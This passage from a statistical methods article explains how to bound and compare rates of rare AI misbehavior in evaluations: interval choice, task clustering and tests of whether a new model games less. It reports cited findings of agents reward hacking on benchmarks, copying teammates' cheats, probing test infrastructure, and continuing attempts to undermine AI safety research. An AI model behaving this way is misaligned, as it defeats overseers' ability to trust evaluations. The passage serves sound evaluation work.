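| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.7/n |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 5.6/n |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 7.2/n |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 8.8/n |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 10.2/n |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 11.7/n |

For larger counts, *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives a formula for the two-sided limits that any statistical package can compute. The upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. The one-sided upper limit uses the 95th percentile instead.

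If gpt-5.6-sol had opened a forbidden file once in its 89 runs under the explicit prohibition, the upper bound would be 4.7/89, or 5.3%, instead of 3.4%. This shortcut overstates the exact bound slightly for 3 incidents in 100 runs (7.8% versus 7.6%) but by more for 3 in 20 (39% versus 34%), so very small evaluations need the exact calculation.

Dividing each number by the count shows how far the true rate could be above the observed one. After one incident the bound is 4.7 times the observed rate, after three it is 2.6 times, and after ten it is 1.7 times, whatever the number of runs. This makes it possible to put a bound on a published percentage when only the number of incidents is known. CAISI's four successful cheats on Cybench were 0.3% of the logs, so the upper bound is 2.3 times that, or about 0.7%. (This treats the logs as independent, which is doubtful when many of them record attempts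 at the same 40 puzzles.)

### Simulations of small AI evaluations

Brown and colleagues based their results on exact probability calculations for general use. Bowyer and colleagues tested the same methods on simulated AI evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in total. They computed intervals for each dataset at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

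The Wald interval fell well short of its stated coverage on small datasets. Part of the shortfall occurs because the interval has zero width, and so misses the true rate, if the answers are all correct or all wrong. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all possible scores. Half of the datasets with three questions therefore have one of these two scores, which limits coverage to 50%. The limit is 82% with 10 questions and 98% with 100.

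The bootstrap also performed poorly. This method draws many new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates. If no incidents were observed, every new sample also has none, so the interval is again 0% to 0%. For 1 incident in 100 runs, the simplest version gives 0% to 3%.

Clopper-Pearson had coverage above the stated level. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level even with very few questions. By 100 questions, all the methods differed much less. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals, which both give 0.2% to 5.4% after rounding for 1 incident in 100.

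A uniform distribution of true rates suits capability scores, which can fall anywhere in the range, but it is a poor model of rare misbehavior because only one in fifty of the simulated rates would be below 2%. Average coverage at 100 questions therefore makes the Wald interval look much better than it is for an agent that games 1% of the time, for which coverage is 63%. Further tests used fixed true rates, but the most extreme was 95%, equivalent to an incident rate of 5%.

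*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates evaluations of fewer than 100 items with true rates as low as 2%, and chooses the Wilson interval as the default for pass-or-fail data. It finds bootstrap intervals overconfident almost everywhere and strongly advises against them at this size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) varies the sample size from 10 to 250 and finds that the Wald interval's coverage sometimes falls to 60% or below in samples under 50. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both do far better. Wilson is slightly narrower, while Clopper-Pearson's coverage never falls below 95%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts the Wilson interval for agents that operate a computer, because the Wald interval has zero width whenever an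 agent succeeds in all its runs or in none.

### When the central limit theorem is enough

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, seems to give the opposite advice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem and using the Wald interval, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Miller states that this advice applies when the number of questions is large, and suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000.

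This is right for the data Miller has in mind. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at either end. The standard error also works for scores that aren't simply pass or fail, and Miller extends it to groups of related questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to compute, no worse on large datasets and much better on small ones.

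Both papers base their advice about the central limit theorem on the number of questions. Miller's condition is a large number, and the full title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues sets the minimum at "a few hundred datapoints". When incidents are rare, an evaluation can follow both papers' advice and still give an unreliable interval. An agent that games 0.1% of the time will produce one incident on average in 1,000 runs, and the Wald interval's coverage will again be about 63%, as it was for a rate of 1% and 100 runs.

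With more incidents, the choice of method matters less, and few readers would draw a different conclusion from one interval than from the other. When gpt-5.6-sol had only a general warning, it gamed 14 of 88 runs. The Wald interval is 8.3% to 23.6% and the Wilson interval is 9.7% to 25.0%, so the Wald interval is about the right width but slightly too low. The Wilson interval is still the better default because it works for both 14 incidents and none. An evaluator doesn't know the count in advance, and switching formulas after seeing it adds confusion.

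None of these methods corrects for correlation between runs. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in strategic games and found that intervals that accounted for repeated trials were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

### Standard errors as error bars

The error bars on many published charts extend one standard error on each side of the score, rather than showing a Wald or Wilson interval. With plenty of data, such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time. Arawjo argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that readers treat the bar as almost certain to contain the true value, and so see differences between models that the data don't support. Arawjo found that Scale AI didn't identify the error bars on its charts, and that Anthropic described how it had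 computed its bars but not what they represented. The only report Arawjo found that plotted 95% intervals was METR's, on the length of tasks that agents can complete.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score. This is fine if the reader knows to double it and the score is based on many successes and failures. For rare incidents, doubling it only gives the Wald interval. One incident in 100 runs gives a one-standard-error bar from 0.0% to 2.0%. Doubling the bar's length raises the top to 3.0%, still far below the Wilson interval's upper limit of 5.4%. The original bar also falls short of its nominal 68% coverage. If the true rate is 1%, the bar contains that rate in 55% of 100-run evaluations. A model with no incidents gets no bar, so the result with the least information about the true rate looks like the most precise one on the chart.

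Suppose a chart compares one model with 1 incident in 100 runs and another with 5 in 100. The one-standard-error bars, 0.0% to 2.0% and 2.8% to 7.2%, do not overlap. The 95% Wilson intervals, 0.2% to 5.4% and 2.2% to 11.2%, overlap widely. But this overlap doesn't prove that the models have the same incident rate. Arawjo notes in an essay that when two 95% intervals just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time if the true values were equal. Deciding whether one model games less than another requires an interval for the difference between their rates.

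## Repeated runs of the same task

All the intervals so far treat runs as independent, but agents often game the same few tasks repeatedly. In METR's June 2025 results, an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a suite of software tasks, and about 30% on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. It gamed every run of one RE-Bench task. Part of the gap between the suites may come from how METR searched. On RE-Bench, METR read every run in the three task families where it had already found gaming through unusually high scores, and it found many failed attempts at gaming that the scores had not revealed. On HCAST, it read only the runs that another model had flagged.

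*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes ten runs of o3 on a training optimization task, and a judge model detected gaming in all ten. With a more situational instruction in the prompt, the count fell to three. A single task can therefore have a very high rate of gaming, but that rate still depends on the setup.

The design of some tasks makes gaming more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) identified nine programming problems with ambiguous instructions, and gaming was much more common on these than on the rest. In some of the nine, the expected output is completely arbitrary, so an honest program will almost never pass the tests.

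Suppose an evaluation runs each of 20 tasks ten times, and the agent games one task every time and the other 19 never. For 10 incidents in 200 runs, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 8%, but it assumes that the runs are independent. Here every run of a task has the same outcome, so the results should be counted as 20 observations, one per task. The upper bound for one incident in 20 is 21.6%.

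### These tasks, or tasks like them

8% is the better answer for the average rate on these 20 tasks, and 21.6% is the better answer for the true rate in the population they came from. Repeating the same tasks makes the estimate for those tasks more precise, but the population rate stays uncertain because a different 20 might have included three easily gamed tasks or none.

Ye (2026) formalizes this distinction for success rates in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. If a model always solves half the problems on a benchmark and never solves the other half, it scores 50% in every repetition, so its measured success rate on those problems has no sampling error. An ordinary binomial interval would still have substantial width. The same interval would be too narrow for new problems, because the repeated answers add no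 information. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who measured this effect in code evaluations with repeated runs. The pooled binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

Some agent benchmarks now calculate uncertainty both with and without the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, uses 26 tasks with three runs each in its analysis of repeated runs. To include the choice of tasks, it draws 26 tasks at random with replacement and then resamples the runs within each. It also does a separate calculation that keeps the tasks fixed and resamples only the runs. This gives a narrow 95% interval for the average score, 0.305 to 0.326, which covers only the randomness of repeated attempts.

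If 20 tasks are each run ten times without misbehavior, the upper bound on the average rate across those 20 tasks is 1.5%, the zero-count bound for 200 independent runs. The bound holds even if the tasks have very different rates, because for a given average, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal. If every task has a rate of 1%, all 200 runs are clean 13.4% of the time. If one task has a rate of 20% and the others zero, the average is still 1%, but all the runs are clean only 10.7% of the time. The 1.5% bound applies only to the average. The upper bound for a single task, based on its ten clean runs, is 25.9%.

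A developer can use the 1.5% figure to judge whether a new version games a fixed set of regression tests. The figure doesn't apply to how often the agent will game other people's tasks, which is usually the more important question. Answering that question requires a measure of how similar the runs of one task are.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Every task has its own gaming rate, q, and the true rate p is the average of q over the population of tasks. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to separate these differences from an agent's inconsistency on a single task. When each run is either an incident or clean, the total variance is p(1 − p), so

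ρ = variance of q between tasks / (p(1 − p)).

Agents with the same true rate of 5% can have very different values of ρ. If an agent games every task 5% of the time, the tasks do not differ and ρ is 0. If it games one task in ten half the time and the rest never, ρ is 0.47. If it always games one task in twenty and never the others, ρ is 1, and a second run of any task adds no information about the population rate. More generally, ρ is 1 for any agent that does the same thing in every run of a task.

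The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the observed rate. With k runs of each task,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ,

and the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. For 20 tasks, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 runs therefore carry as much information about the average as 200/5.5, or about 36, independent runs. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 20/ρ, which is 40.

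When a dataset contains both incidents and clean runs, ρ can be estimated by comparing two mean squares. MSB measures how much the task averages differ from one another, and MSW measures how much the runs differ within a task. The estimate is

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW).

Kwon (2026) published the counts needed for this calculation in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and ran four AI review systems three times on each file. Across the eight files, the simplest of Kwon's own systems found the defect in 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 2, 2 and 1 of the three runs. These counts give an MSB of 0.548 and an MSW of 0.125, so ρ is 0.423/0.798, or 0.53. The design effect is 2.06, so the 24 runs give about as much information as 12 independent runs. For the other three systems, ρ is between 0.34 and 0.50.

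These estimates are rough because they come from success rates on only eight clusters (the files), but they make ρ = 0.5 a reasonable value to try in an example. Gaming could easily have a higher ρ than success, since the agent either can or can't access a forbidden answer file on a given task. It could also have a lower ρ if the agent games only occasionally and by accident.

### Twenty tasks with ten clean runs each

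When no incidents are seen, the quickest way to get an upper bound is to put the effective sample size into the zero-count formula. With ρ = 0.5 and 36.4 effective runs, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/36.4) = 7.9%. It is better to calculate the probability of seeing no incidents directly, because the bound depends on that probability and the design effect describes the variance of an average.

The usual model for repeated runs is the beta-binomial. It assumes that each task's misbehavior rate is drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and that runs of the same task are independent given that rate. The average rate is p = a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). If ρ is 0.5, then a + b = 1, so a = p and b = 1 − p.

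Under this model, every clean run of a task makes it more likely that the task is one the agent rarely games. The chance of an incident is p in the first run. After one clean run it is p/2, after two clean runs p/3, and after nine p/10. The probability that all ten runs of a task are clean is therefore

(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10).

The tasks are independent, so the probability of a clean record on all 20 is this product raised to the 20th power. Setting that probability to 0.05 requires each task to be clean with probability 0.05^(1/20) = 0.861. Solving for p numerically gives p = 5.0%.

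With 20 tasks, ten clean runs each and ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial upper bound is 5.0%, more than three times the 1.5% for independent runs. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer if the runs are first converted to an equivalent number of independent ones. Ten clean runs of one task count for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 independent runs, so the 20 tasks count for about 59, and the bound is 3/59 = 5.1%. For other values of ρ, the chance of an incident after j clean runs is p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + jρ), where p is the chance on the first run. Dividing this by p and adding the results for j = 0 to 9 gives the number of independent runs that each task counts for.

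| Method | ρ | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.1 | 140 | 2.1% |
| Design effect | 0.1 | 105 | 2.8% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.5 | 59 | 5.0% |
| Design effect | 0.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| Each task all-or-nothing | 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

The two methods agree when ρ is 0 or 1. For values in between, the design effect gives a higher bound here because it reflects how much the average varies between evaluations. A few heavily gamed tasks make that variation large, even though an evaluator who tests just one of them ten times will probably notice the gaming.

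The beta-binomial bound assumes a particular shape for the distribution of task rates, which ρ alone doesn't determine. If the agent games a small share of tasks slightly more than half the time and never games the others, ρ can still be 0.5, but the upper bound is then 7.5%. No other shape with this ρ gives a higher bound, so the design-effect figure of 7.9% is slightly too cautious whatever the shape. An evaluator who has an estimate of ρ but doesn't know how the task rates are distributed could reasonably use the design-effect figure.

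The all-or-nothing bound doesn't require an estimate of ρ. A task is at most as likely to be clean in all ten runs as in the first run alone, so the probability of a clean record is at most (1 − p)^20. The resulting bound of 13.9%, the same as from one clean run of each task, holds for any amount of clustering within tasks, provided that the 20 tasks are independent draws from the population.

Clustering also raises the chance of missing an agent that games. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that 200 independent runs are all clean is 13%. If the 200 runs are instead split into ten runs on each of 20 tasks, with a within-task correlation of ρ = 0.5, that chance is 56% under the beta-binomial model.

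Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, account for clustering when they report a zero count. They tested a method for finding faults in a simulated decision-making system with 24 components, 20 of which produced enough data to assess. The method wrongly reported a fault in none of the 20, which gives a one-sided upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each level of demand gives 54 units with no false reports and a bound of 5.4%, which they present as only descriptive. Their formal test comprised 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but they state that an episode is "not an independent statistical unit." Treating the episodes as independent would have produced a bound below one in a million.

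### Clustered standard errors

If there are incidents to analyze, an evaluator can let the data determine the effect of clustering. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. Score each run 1 for an incident and 0 for a clean run, and let s̄ be the average of all n scores. Then

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs of the same task. If two runs of a task both lie on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the standard error grows. Miller calls the formula a "sliding scale". When runs of a task always agree, each task counts as one observation, and when they are unrelated the result is the ordinary standard error.

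Suppose an evaluation again runs each of 20 tasks ten times and finds 10 incidents in the 200 runs. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 percentage points however the incidents are distributed across tasks. The clustered standard error is 4.9 points if all ten incidents come from the same task and 1.1 points if ten tasks have one incident each.

Miller also calculated clustered standard errors for real benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages each, it was 1.88 times the ordinary one. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which for clusters of ten implies a ρ of about 0.28. MGSM's 2,500 questions therefore carry roughly as much information as 700 independent ones.

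Repeated runs of a task are a cluster in exactly this sense. Miller warns against pooling them as if they were separate questions, and suggests averaging the runs of each task and calculating the standard error from the task averages. The variance of the result is then

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / k) / number of tasks.

Adding repeats reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeats can reduce the total variance by at most two thirds.

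The right choice of cluster isn't always obvious. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, advises clustering on the unit of randomization, such as a passage of text. If an evaluator chose 20 software repositories and wrote five tasks for each, the repositories are the clusters, even if the agent attempts each task only once.

### Why these methods fail on a clean record

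After 200 clean runs, every score and the average are 0, so the clustered standard error is 0 too. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, gives an interval of zero width, as the ordinary bootstrap does.

ρ can't be estimated from a clean record either. The mean squares between and within tasks are both zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. An agent that games every task 0.1% of the time and one that games 1 in 1,000 tasks every time and the rest never will usually both show no gaming on 20 tasks. The evaluator has to estimate ρ from other runs, such as those of an earlier model that gamed some of the same tasks, or of the same model under a more permissive prompt. Whether that estimate applies to a model that games much less is a matter of judgment. An evaluator who reports 5.0% should therefore state the assumed ρ and give the 13.9%, which doesn't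 depend on it.

Observing a few incidents doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example where all ten incidents came from one task, the clustered standard error gives a 95% interval from −4.6% to 14.6%, while the exact interval for one incident in 20 is 0.1% to 24.9%. The clustered formula corrects the effective sample size but still relies on the normal approximation, which works badly when only one cluster contains incidents. In simulations of clustered questions with little data, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither ordinary nor clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem had their stated coverage.

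Simulations in Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026) suggest that the cluster bootstrap has a similar problem at low rates. The paper studied AI models that review code and flag defects. Its dataset had 110 defective programs written for 56 programming problems, so most problems appeared twice, and 150 correct programs written for 143 problems. Dong simulated flags on both sets, assuming a within-problem agreement of 0.5, and calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling whole problems. When the true flag rate was 3%, the nominal 95% interval contained it in only about 80% of simulations for the defective programs and about 89% for the correct ones.

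Evaluations with no flags explain part of the shortfall in coverage. At a true rate of 3%, between 4% and 18% of evaluations with 110 programs and 56 problems would have no flags, depending on how closely programs for the same problem agree, and each would produce an interval from 0% to 0%. Dong found coverage close to 95% at the higher rates in the paper's main results, and warns that intervals for rates below about 10% may be too narrow. The simulation had 400 repetitions at each rate and assumed a single level of agreement, so the 80% figure does not apply generally. Dong describes it as evidence of potential undercoverage, but it is still a good reason not to trust a cluster bootstrap for an agent that games tasks a few percent of the time, especially since many of the relevant evaluations have fewer than 56 tasks.

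### A result that disappeared

Ignoring clusters can also create an apparent difference between systems. In Kwon's study of code review, one system found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 24 runs as independent, gives a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 1.7% of the time if the systems were equally good. This would count as a significant improvement at the usual threshold of 0.05.

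But the 24 runs came from only eight files. Across the four systems, the three runs either all succeeded or all failed in 21 of the 32 combinations of system and file. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with a permutation test that treats the file as the unit. For each file, the test takes the difference between the two systems' success counts. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one. The test therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every combination and calculates how often the total is at least as large as the observed one.

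The two systems had the same count on three files, and the better system was ahead on the other five. Five differences have 32 possible combinations of signs, and only two of those give all five the same sign, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The p-value for a second comparison, 18 of 24 against 9 of 24, rose from 0.019 to 0.109, and neither result remained significant.

This doesn't prove that the systems are equally good. Kwon says the design could not observe the effect, and estimates that a better test would need between 12 and 25 files. Even without accounting for clustering, a standard correction for making four comparisons would have raised both p-values to 0.068. Results also varied widely by chance between runs. Two of the systems used identical prompts in their first round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20 of 24.

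Kwon applied the same caution to a zero count. One system made 178 claims about the code, and the scoring model judged none of them false. Treating the claims as independent gives a two-sided upper bound of 2.1% on the error rate. Kwon reported this figure for reference but refused to use it as a limit. If all the claims about one file were right or wrong together, there would be only eight independent observations, and the two-sided bound would be 37%. The actual dependence between claims is presumably much weaker, but the zero count can't be used to measure it.

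### Recomputing the Reward Hacking Benchmark

The choice of unit makes a large difference to Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (ICML 2026), one of the most detailed published studies of gaming. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, searching service logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from several files. Each family has six steps. In the log family, for instance, the agent finds an unusual period in a log, extracts the relevant entries, joins them to other records, works out the cause, writes a repair script and tests it.

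In independent mode, the grader scores each step separately, and the 40 single tasks counted earlier are ten instances from each family. In chained mode, later steps use the results of earlier ones, and there are 35 chains, five of each length. A program generates the data for every instance, so two instances of the same step have the same instructions but different data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gamed none of the standard tasks, and the paper gives an upper bound of 1.3% for both. It uses a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval and counts each step in independent mode and each chain in chained mode as one observation. The paper doesn't state the total, but 40 instances of six steps plus 35 chains make 275 observations, and zero incidents in 275 gives an upper bound of 1.3%. The intervals for other models also fit a total of 275. DeepSeek-V3's interval of 0.1% to 2.6% matches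 2 incidents, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10.0% to 18.5% matches 38.

The published rates don't fit this total. Two incidents in 275 would be 0.7%, but the paper reports 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. This equals the plain average of the model's rates in the four families, but one of those rates is 0.4%, which would require at least 223 observations in a single family, and a total of 275 gives each family only about 69. So the intervals are very probably based on 275 observations, and the rates must come from some other calculation.

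Counting 275 observations treats the six steps of an instance as independent. Counting each instance and each chain as one episode instead gives 75 episodes and raises the two-sided upper bound to 4.8%. This grouping may be too strict, because the paper describes each step in independent mode as a standalone task. But the whole benchmark has only 24 distinct steps, and every observation is a new version of one of them or a chain of several.

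| Unit | Number | One-sided upper bound | Two-sided upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored step or chain | 275 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Instance or chain | 75 | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Distinct step | 24 | 11.7% | 14.2% |
| Task family | 4 | 52.7% | 60.2% |

Each bound suits a different claim. The 1.3% bound applies to the average rate over these particular steps and chains, with new data from the same generators. The 4.8% bound uses the episode as its unit and applies to the share of whole jobs in which the agent games at least once. A claim about other steps of a similar kind should start from the 24 distinct steps, which give a bound of 14.2%. This is a worst case because it assumes that a model would game either every version of a step or none. A beta-binomial calculation would give a lower figure if the counts for each step were available.

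The results for other models suggest that the bound of 60.2% for new families is much too pessimistic. o3's gaming rate ranged from 7.5% to 14.5% across the four families, which is no more variation than chance would produce with about 69 observations in each. There may be a small real difference, because the data pipeline family had the lowest rate for all eleven models that gamed at all. But nothing suggests that a model always games in some families and never in others. The same comparison for the 24 steps would be more useful and easy to publish. One sign that steps differ is that the gaming rate in chains rose sharply at a length of five. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step, which in every family is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see.

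The paper's harder variants show that a correct bound can be far from the rate a user will experience. Thaman made the honest solution more laborious by enlarging the data, adding decoys and tightening time and memory limits, but left the opportunities for gaming unchanged. The median successful honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed 1.8% of these variants and Claude Opus 4.5 gamed 1.2%. Thaman gives no denominators for these rates, so we can't calculate intervals for them, and reports that neither model's increase is significant by itself. The evidence for an increase is that none of the 13 models gamed less on the harder variants. The 1.8% is higher than the 1.3% bound but doesn't contradict it, because the bound applies only to the standard tasks.

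## Testing the claim that a new model no longer games

A developer who says that a new model no longer games its tasks could mean that nobody saw an incident, that the true rate is below some threshold, that the rate is lower than the old model's, or that the behavior is gone. Observing no incidents in 200 independent runs supports these claims to very different degrees.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | After 0 incidents in 200 independent runs |
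|---|---|---|
| No incident was seen | The number of runs, the tasks and the detector | True |
| The rate is below a threshold | An upper bound below the threshold | Supported for thresholds of 1.5% or more |
| The rate fell | A comparison with the old model in the same setup | Depends on the old model's results |
| The behavior is gone | More than any number of runs can supply | Not supported |

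Whether a model meets a threshold is a separate question from whether it has improved. If the old model gamed 40% of runs and the new one games 10%, the new one has improved but would still fail a 5% threshold. If the old model gamed 0.5% of runs, a new model with no gaming in 200 runs would meet that threshold, but this wouldn't show improvement, because the old model had a 37% chance of the same result. A threshold claim also applies only to the kind of tasks in the test, as Thaman's harder variants showed.

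### Why no number of runs shows that gaming is gone

More clean runs lower the upper bound on an agent's true rate of gaming but never bring it to zero, because a low enough rate could easily produce the same clean record. For example, an agent that games once in ten million runs has a 90% chance of a clean record in a million.

Using a prior doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose an evaluator assigns a 50% probability to the model never gaming and spreads the other 50% uniformly over rates from 0 to 1. After 200 clean runs, the probability that the model never games is 99.5%. But this prior treats rates too low for 200 runs to detect as extremely unlikely from the start. If the evaluator instead spreads the other 50% evenly over the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million to 1, the same runs give a probability of only 64%.

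The runs also cover only some conditions, so a test of single agents can miss cheating that happens in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar example. External testers found no case in which the model undermined AI safety research unprompted. But when they gave it transcripts in which an agent had already begun to do so, an early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. So a new model can show no misbehavior in one condition and still misbehave more often than the old model in another.

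A developer can sometimes rule out one kind of gaming by changing the environment, such as by deleting the answer file so that no agent can copy from it. That conclusion depends on knowing how the environment works, and it doesn't extend to other shortcuts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether prompts could stop models from cheating on hacking puzzles. Cheating became less common, but it also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test infrastructure.

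### Three incidents against none

Whether the rate fell is a question that runs can answer, though small counts often leave it open. Suppose the old model gamed 3 of 200 runs and the new model gamed 0 of 200. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both models have the same true rate. It takes the total, three incidents in 400 runs, as given. If the models don't differ, any three of the 400 runs are equally likely to be the incidents, and the chance that all three belong to the old model is

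(200 × 199 × 198) / (400 × 399 × 398) = 0.124.

The reverse result, with all three incidents from the new model, has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.248. If nothing had changed, about a quarter of comparisons with three incidents in total would end three to zero in one direction or the other.

If both models game at the same rate and have the same number of runs, each incident is about equally likely to come from either model, so k incidents against zero give a p-value of roughly 2 × (1/2)^k. With 200 runs each, five incidents against zero give 0.061 and six give 0.030. The old model therefore needs about six incidents before zero incidents from the new one is a significant difference at the usual threshold of 0.05.

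This requirement depends somewhat on the test. An evaluator who decided in advance to look only for a fall could use the one-sided p-value, which is half as large, and then five incidents would be enough. Fisher's test is also conservative because, as with the Clopper-Pearson interval, incidents come in whole numbers. Under Barnard's test, which is less conservative, five incidents against zero is significant even with a two-sided p-value. Three against zero is not significant under any of these tests.

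An evaluator can make up for a low incident count in the old model by running the new model more times. If the evaluator has only 200 runs of the old model, with 3 incidents, about 340 runs of the new model with no incidents give a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

Sometimes the old rate is known almost exactly, for example from a very large number of logged runs. Suppose it is 0.7%, the rate METR reported for an early version of o3 on HCAST. The evaluator then needs enough clean runs to bring the zero-count bound below 0.7%:

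n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.993) = 426.5, or 427 runs.

If the 0.7% is only an estimate from 7 incidents in 1,000 runs, the requirement rises to about 530 clean runs. Meeting either requirement shows only that the rate fell by some amount. Showing that it fell by at least half takes 855 clean runs if the old rate is known to be 0.7%.

### How large the fall was

A p-value doesn't give the size of the change. For rare incidents the most useful measure is often the ratio of the new true rate to the old one, written r. If both models have the same number of runs, each incident comes from the old model with probability 1/(1 + r), so all k incidents come from the old model with probability (1/(1 + r))^k. Setting this to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the ratio:

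r = 0.05^(−1/k) − 1.

| Old model's incidents, against zero | Upper bound on the ratio | Smallest fall the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.71 | None |
| 5 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 90% |

If the old model had six incidents and the new model had none, the observed rate has fallen by 100%, but the data support only a fall of at least 35%. If the old model had three and the new model had none, the new model's true rate could be up to 71% higher than the old one's. Supporting a claim that gaming fell tenfold requires 32 incidents from the old model and none from the new one. The formula doesn't include the number of runs, so six incidents against none in 20,000 runs of each model still supports only a fall of at least 35%.

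When the new model also games some runs, the same reasoning gives a two-sided interval. Suppose the old model gamed 10 of 200 runs and the new one gamed 2 of 200. The new model then has 2 of the 12 incidents, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 2.1% to 48.4%. Dividing each end by one minus itself gives the ratio of the new model's gaming rate to the old model's, which is between 0.02 and 0.94. The observed fall is 80%, but the true fall could be from 6% to 98%.

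The other common measure is the difference between the rates. Robert Newcombe's method builds its interval from the two Wilson intervals. If the old model's observed rate is p₁, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and the new model's is p₂, with limits l₂ and u₂, the ends of the interval for the fall are

lower end = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper end = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

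For 3 incidents in 200 runs against 0 in 200, the 95% interval for the change in rate runs from a rise of 0.6 percentage points to a fall of 4.3 points. For 6 in 200 against 0 in 200, it runs from a fall of 0.5 points to a fall of 6.4 points. For the chart comparison of 1 incident in 100 runs with 5 in 100, where the Wilson intervals overlapped, the same method gives an interval of −1.3 to 10.2 points for the difference, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21. Those data therefore don't show that either model games less.

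The difference between the old and new models' gaming rates is useful for estimating how many incidents the new model will avoid, but the ratio is usually more informative about whether training changed the model's behavior. A fall from 3% to 1% and a fall from 41% to 39% are both two percentage points, but the first removes two-thirds of the gaming and the second only about 5%.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

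These methods treat the two sets of runs as separate samples. Evaluators usually give both models the same tasks, so they can compare the models task by task. If each model runs each task once, McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model gamed. Let b be the number that only the old model gamed and c the number that only the new model gamed. If the models have the same true rate, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to have been gamed by either model, so the test calculates the p-value by treating them as tosses of a fair coin.

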